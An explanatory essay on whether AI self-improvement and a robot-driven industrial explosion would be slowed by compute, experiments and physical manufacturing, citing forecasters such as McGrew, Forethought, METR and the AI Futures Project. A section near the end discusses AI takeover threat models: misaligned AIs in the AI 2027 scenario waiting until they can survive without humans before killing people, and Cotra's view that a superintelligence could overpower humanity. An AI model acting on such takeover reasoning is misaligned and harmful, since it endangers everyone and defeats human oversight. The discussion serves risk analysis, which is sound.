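The 20% is only an example, and the true share varies widely. In Ginkgo's project the reactions could have taken as little as 3% of the time, which would allow a speed-up of about 33 times, while a study of how long mice live is almost all waiting. A single average for all of physical technology would hide these differences. Fields with quick experiments would probably advance faster, and the slow ones would delay any product that depended on them.

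### AI research runs on code and chips

AI research falls between the digital and physical channels. A researcher can change an algorithm, train a model with it and test the result entirely in software. But each experiment occupies chips for hours or months, and somebody has to make those chips, put up a building for them and supply the power. A company can switch its chips to a new idea within minutes, much faster than it can double the number of chips it has.

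Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, argues that this will keep AI from improving itself explosively. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, summarises his interview on the No Priors podcast. He rejects a popular argument that automating 50% of AI researchers' work would double the pace of progress, automating 90% would multiply it by ten, and automating 99% by a hundred.

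The numbers come from the same formula, assuming that the automated work takes no time and the remaining human work is the bottleneck. They are right only if research needs nothing except researchers' time. McGrew says that even in 2024, OpenAI was limited by the supply, location and connections of its graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models), not by the number of researchers.

He estimates that AI companies now get about 35% of the discoveries they could get from their GPUs, and that fully automated researchers might raise this to 90%. The same chips would then produce 2.6 times as much research, an improvement McGrew compares to the one from GPT-4o to reasoning models such as o3. Going from 90% to 99% would add only another 10%, so progress would again depend on building more data centres. Even a far more capable AI would need existing machines, such as bulldozers, to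 build the factories that make more of them.

The weakness of this argument is that the 100% can grow. If someone finds an algorithm that trains an equally good model with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Forethought says AI algorithms at least double in efficiency every year, so the most researchers could get out of a given set of chips keeps rising.

Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) is about whether there could be what Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself smarter by improving its algorithms, without new chips or data centres. Forethought expects this to be faster and harder to govern than an explosion that has to wait for factories.

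The outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI researchers double the efficiency of their own software in six months, so the same chips can run twice as many of them. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research, the larger workforce finishes it in four and a half months, and each doubling after that is quicker still. If it takes three times as much research, the next doubling takes nine months, and each one after that is slower:

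| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | just under 2 years |
| 2 times | 5 years |
| 3 times | 57 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. A moderate difference in how fast ideas run out determines whether those doublings take two years or most of a lifetime, and nobody has measured that rate well.

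The example also assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the research, which would require twice as many experiments. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human. If experiments on chips took up half of a project's time, this speedup would only double the project's pace, unless better software also reduced the computing time the experiments need.

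Small experiments may not solve this problem, as the podcast discusses. Some of the most important ideas in AI pay off only at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A company could use its chips for one full-sized experiment or for a thousand that are each a thousandth of the size, but the small ones might lead it to reject an idea that would have worked at full size.

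### What the evidence from Anthropic can settle

In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Two months later, the research group METR published a study based on 11 weeks inside Anthropic. METR found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

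Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Their group, the AI Futures Project, had thought this very unlikely so soon. The chance was under 4% even in its most aggressive model, from less than three months earlier.

This is strong evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but weaker evidence that it can do so without new hardware. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training. But *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay on the blog Hyperdimensional by an OpenAI employee, points out that Anthropic also uses computing to run the AI that writes code, designs experiments and analyses results, and that every leading company has enormously expanded the computing it uses for this work. Some of the acceleration may come from having more chips. Outsiders can't tell how much, because Anthropic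 removed the most important evidence from the public version, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project debated the same evidence in late November. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil defines the scenario as a loop on a fixed pool of chips that continues for many orders of magnitude and yields something like ten years of progress in six months. He gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Patel notes that either probability is high enough to need a plan, which makes the difference smaller than it sounds.

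### What forecasters expect of robots

Even a successful software explosion would produce only better AI. Anson Ho and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, think it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly after it automates AI research. They are less sure that enough brilliant AI workers could then build, say, molecular nanotechnology within a couple of years.

They propose choosing one technology and defining it exactly, making explicit assumptions about the AI (how many workers, how fast, with what machines), and estimating how long the technology would take to develop. The only public example they can think of is Binder's design for a cheap solar power system. They don't think growth of the whole economy can replace this kind of estimate, because we could know that output had risen a hundredfold and still not know whether anyone could upload a brain.

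Ho and Denain argue that a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do would be useful even if, as some object, nobody can predict what it would do. For example, if a billion AIs as good as top human experts could develop nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too.

They also point to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. His being right is a good reason to take such calculations seriously, but the delay shows how much work can remain after the theory is right. AI might shorten those 41 years a great deal, but engineers would still have to test physical rockets and learn from a few failures.

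Most forecasters give dates for AI and say much less about robots:

| | AI | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A 35–65% chance, before 2028, of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Robots building more robots in 2028, in its *AI 2027* scenario |
| Erdil | Full automation by 2040, as a median | Simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed in 2027 |
| McGrew | One big jump when AI automates research, then a wait for hardware | Many kinds of specialised machine within about ten years, and later factories that build factories |
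| Smith | Superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years | Achievable with the current type of AI, with no date |

The AI Futures Project has the tightest schedule. In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland says the *AI 2027* scenario has an intelligence explosion in 2027, an industrial explosion in 2028, and AI in practical control of everything by 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that people start to colonise space around the same time. It also suggests treating the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed. The project has only recently moved its forecasts for AI back to 2027.

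The industrial part is harder to believe on that timetable. Denain and Rivière consider production of five to ten million humanoids a year plausible only by the end of 2030. Robots could well start building robots in 2028, but there would be few of them unless superintelligence could build factories much faster than anyone has.

According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median for US economic growth above 5% a year was once around 2055 to 2060. One reason was Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people do without thinking, such as seeing and handling objects, are hard to automate. Fast growth and full automation are different milestones, so the dates aren't directly comparable, but his timelines have evidently shortened a lot. A robot that folds laundry at human speed would be good evidence against the paradox, but it wouldn't tell us much about how soon there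 would be a hundred million of them.

McGrew doesn't think most factory work needs humanoids. He says existing robot arms are accurate enough for 90% of tasks and mainly lack software. An automated production line can take half a year to set up and become useless when a part changes shape, whereas a factory can retrain a person in a day. His company, Arda, wants to cut the changeover of an automated line to seven days. If that works, some of the five million industrial robots already in use could become much more useful without anyone building new ones, and part of the physical economy would change sooner than his remarks about bulldozers suggest.

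Smith expects change to come in bursts. He argues that a technology contributes little until it becomes worth adopting for a particular use, then raises productivity very rapidly for a short time. Suppose a robot costs $40 an hour to run and gets 20% cheaper each year. It becomes cheaper than a $30-an-hour worker after about 16 months, but takes just over three years to undercut one who earns $20. Growth in each trade might be close to explosive while the economy as a whole grew fairly smoothly. Each burst would still depend on the supply of robots, and employers who suddenly wanted a million of them would have to wait for them to be built.

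Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, puts more weight on adoption. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, though he takes the possibility of AI improving itself seriously. One reason, which Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, is that products such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before developers can learn from the failures. This takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. The problem is much smaller for a machine in a sealed factory, where the owner can accept the failures.

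Forecasts that sound far apart can assume similar growth rates. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the person debating Cotra expects that going from a humanoid that works as well as a person to 100 million or a billion of them will take 10 to 20 years. Growing from a first batch of 1,000 to a billion takes 20 doublings, which would mean a doubling every 6 to 12 months. That is at least as fast as Forethought's tentative estimate of about a year for the first doublings of self-replicating robots. The two sides differ on when the first good humanoid will exist and on whether the doublings would then get shorter.

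### Superhuman thought in a world with few robots

If the doublings start slowly, there will be a period in which AI thinks much better than people but has few machines of its own. Forethought expects the industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion and to be slower, partly because AI is improving faster than robots. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and algorithms improve faster than that. Forethought guesses that robots take one to four years to become twice as efficient.

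During this period AI would affect software, science and finance first, and could act physically only through people and the machines they already own. This limit wouldn't necessarily make the period safe. In remarks quoted by Mother Jones in November 2026, Cotra said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. If the feedback loop runs its course, she expects the resulting AI to develop new weapons very quickly and overpower humanity easily. In that case, her expectations are much closer to the fast view than to the slow one.

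How quickly a weapon could follow depends on what it needs. A computer virus needs no factory, and a biological virus needs a laboratory but then copies itself. Combat robots would need the same motors and gearboxes as any other robots, so a shortage of those parts would delay a robot attack but give people hardly any protection from either kind of virus.

The speed of building robots also affects how long an AI would need people. An AI that killed everyone while humans still ran the power stations would soon lose its electricity. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned AIs (those whose goals conflict with people's) wait until 2030, when they are almost certain they can survive alone. If robots took ten more years to build, the AIs might have to wait that much longer, and people would have those extra years to notice and react.

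But the time to react may run out well before the robots are ready. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi distinguishes when AI reaches some capability, when it affects the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. In *AI 2027*, the decision that matters is a committee's vote in 2027 on whether to slow down, and the robots multiply in 2028. A person who waited to see robots before worrying would have about two years of warning that the AIs might kill people, but it would be too late to prevent it.

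One of the main practical differences between Cotra's scenarios is therefore how much physical warning people would get. On the slow view, they would see new chip factories, power stations and robots before AI could do all of science. On the fast view, the world outside would look normal during the most important months. McGrew remarks that even now the street outside the window has hardly changed in ten years, despite everything language models have learned to do in that time.

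The earliest signs would be in the companies' own records of how much research AI does and how fast it improves. Forethought's podcast argues for publishing this data because it would help settle whether a software explosion is possible. Anthropic's redactions suggest that companies won't publish it willingly, since it could help their competitors.

Views also differ on how much slowing AI down would help. Smith calculates that halving the pace might move an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and doesn't think a delay of a few years would make much difference. Cotra thinks a year or two could be very valuable if it gave people time to absorb the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with that of 2200.

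The physical economy can also change quickly when AI progress is slower. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The economy still roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Industry is transformed years before superintelligence arrives, which reverses the usual order. This is possible because the AI running a robot only needs to be about as capable as the person the robot replaces.

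### What a lead in AI is worth

The same assumptions determine how much a country would gain by reaching advanced AI first. Cotra argues that a six-month lead could give a country the power to impose its will on everyone else if it translated into a lead of centuries in weapons technology. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one of them six months behind. The leader's advantage, in years of progress at the old pace, depends on how fast physical technology is improving:

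| Pace of physical technology | Value of a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times the old pace | 9 months |
| 5 times | 2.5 years |
| 25 times | 12.5 years |
| 400 times | 200 years |

At five times the old pace, the leader would have somewhat better weapons than its rival. Such leads are familiar and haven't usually allowed one great power to dominate another. At 400 times the old pace, the gap would be more like that between muskets and nuclear missiles. Small changes in how many experiments AI needs can therefore matter more for the balance of power than small changes in when AGI arrives.

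The leader would also have to build the weapons. If its industrial output doubled every year, a six-month lead would give it only 41% more output than an equal rival. A rival that began with twice as much industry could start a year later and still draw level. A Forethought podcast episode raises the possibility that an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance. But if output doubled every month, a six-month lead would give the leader 64 times the output of an equal rival, and starting with twice as much industry would help the rival little.

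The episode also suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. That figure would follow from normal growth of about 2.3% a year, which doubles an economy in 30 years. But a country with twice as many people, factories and tanks as its neighbour has twice the GDP even if its technology is no better. The estimate is more convincing if the extra output goes into research.

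A lead in AI is also easier to lose than a lead in industry. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trained an AI able to take over its research in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. China could use a stolen model as soon as it had enough chips to run it, and the American lead in software might shrink from six months to a few days. China couldn't copy factories the same way and would have to build any it lacked.
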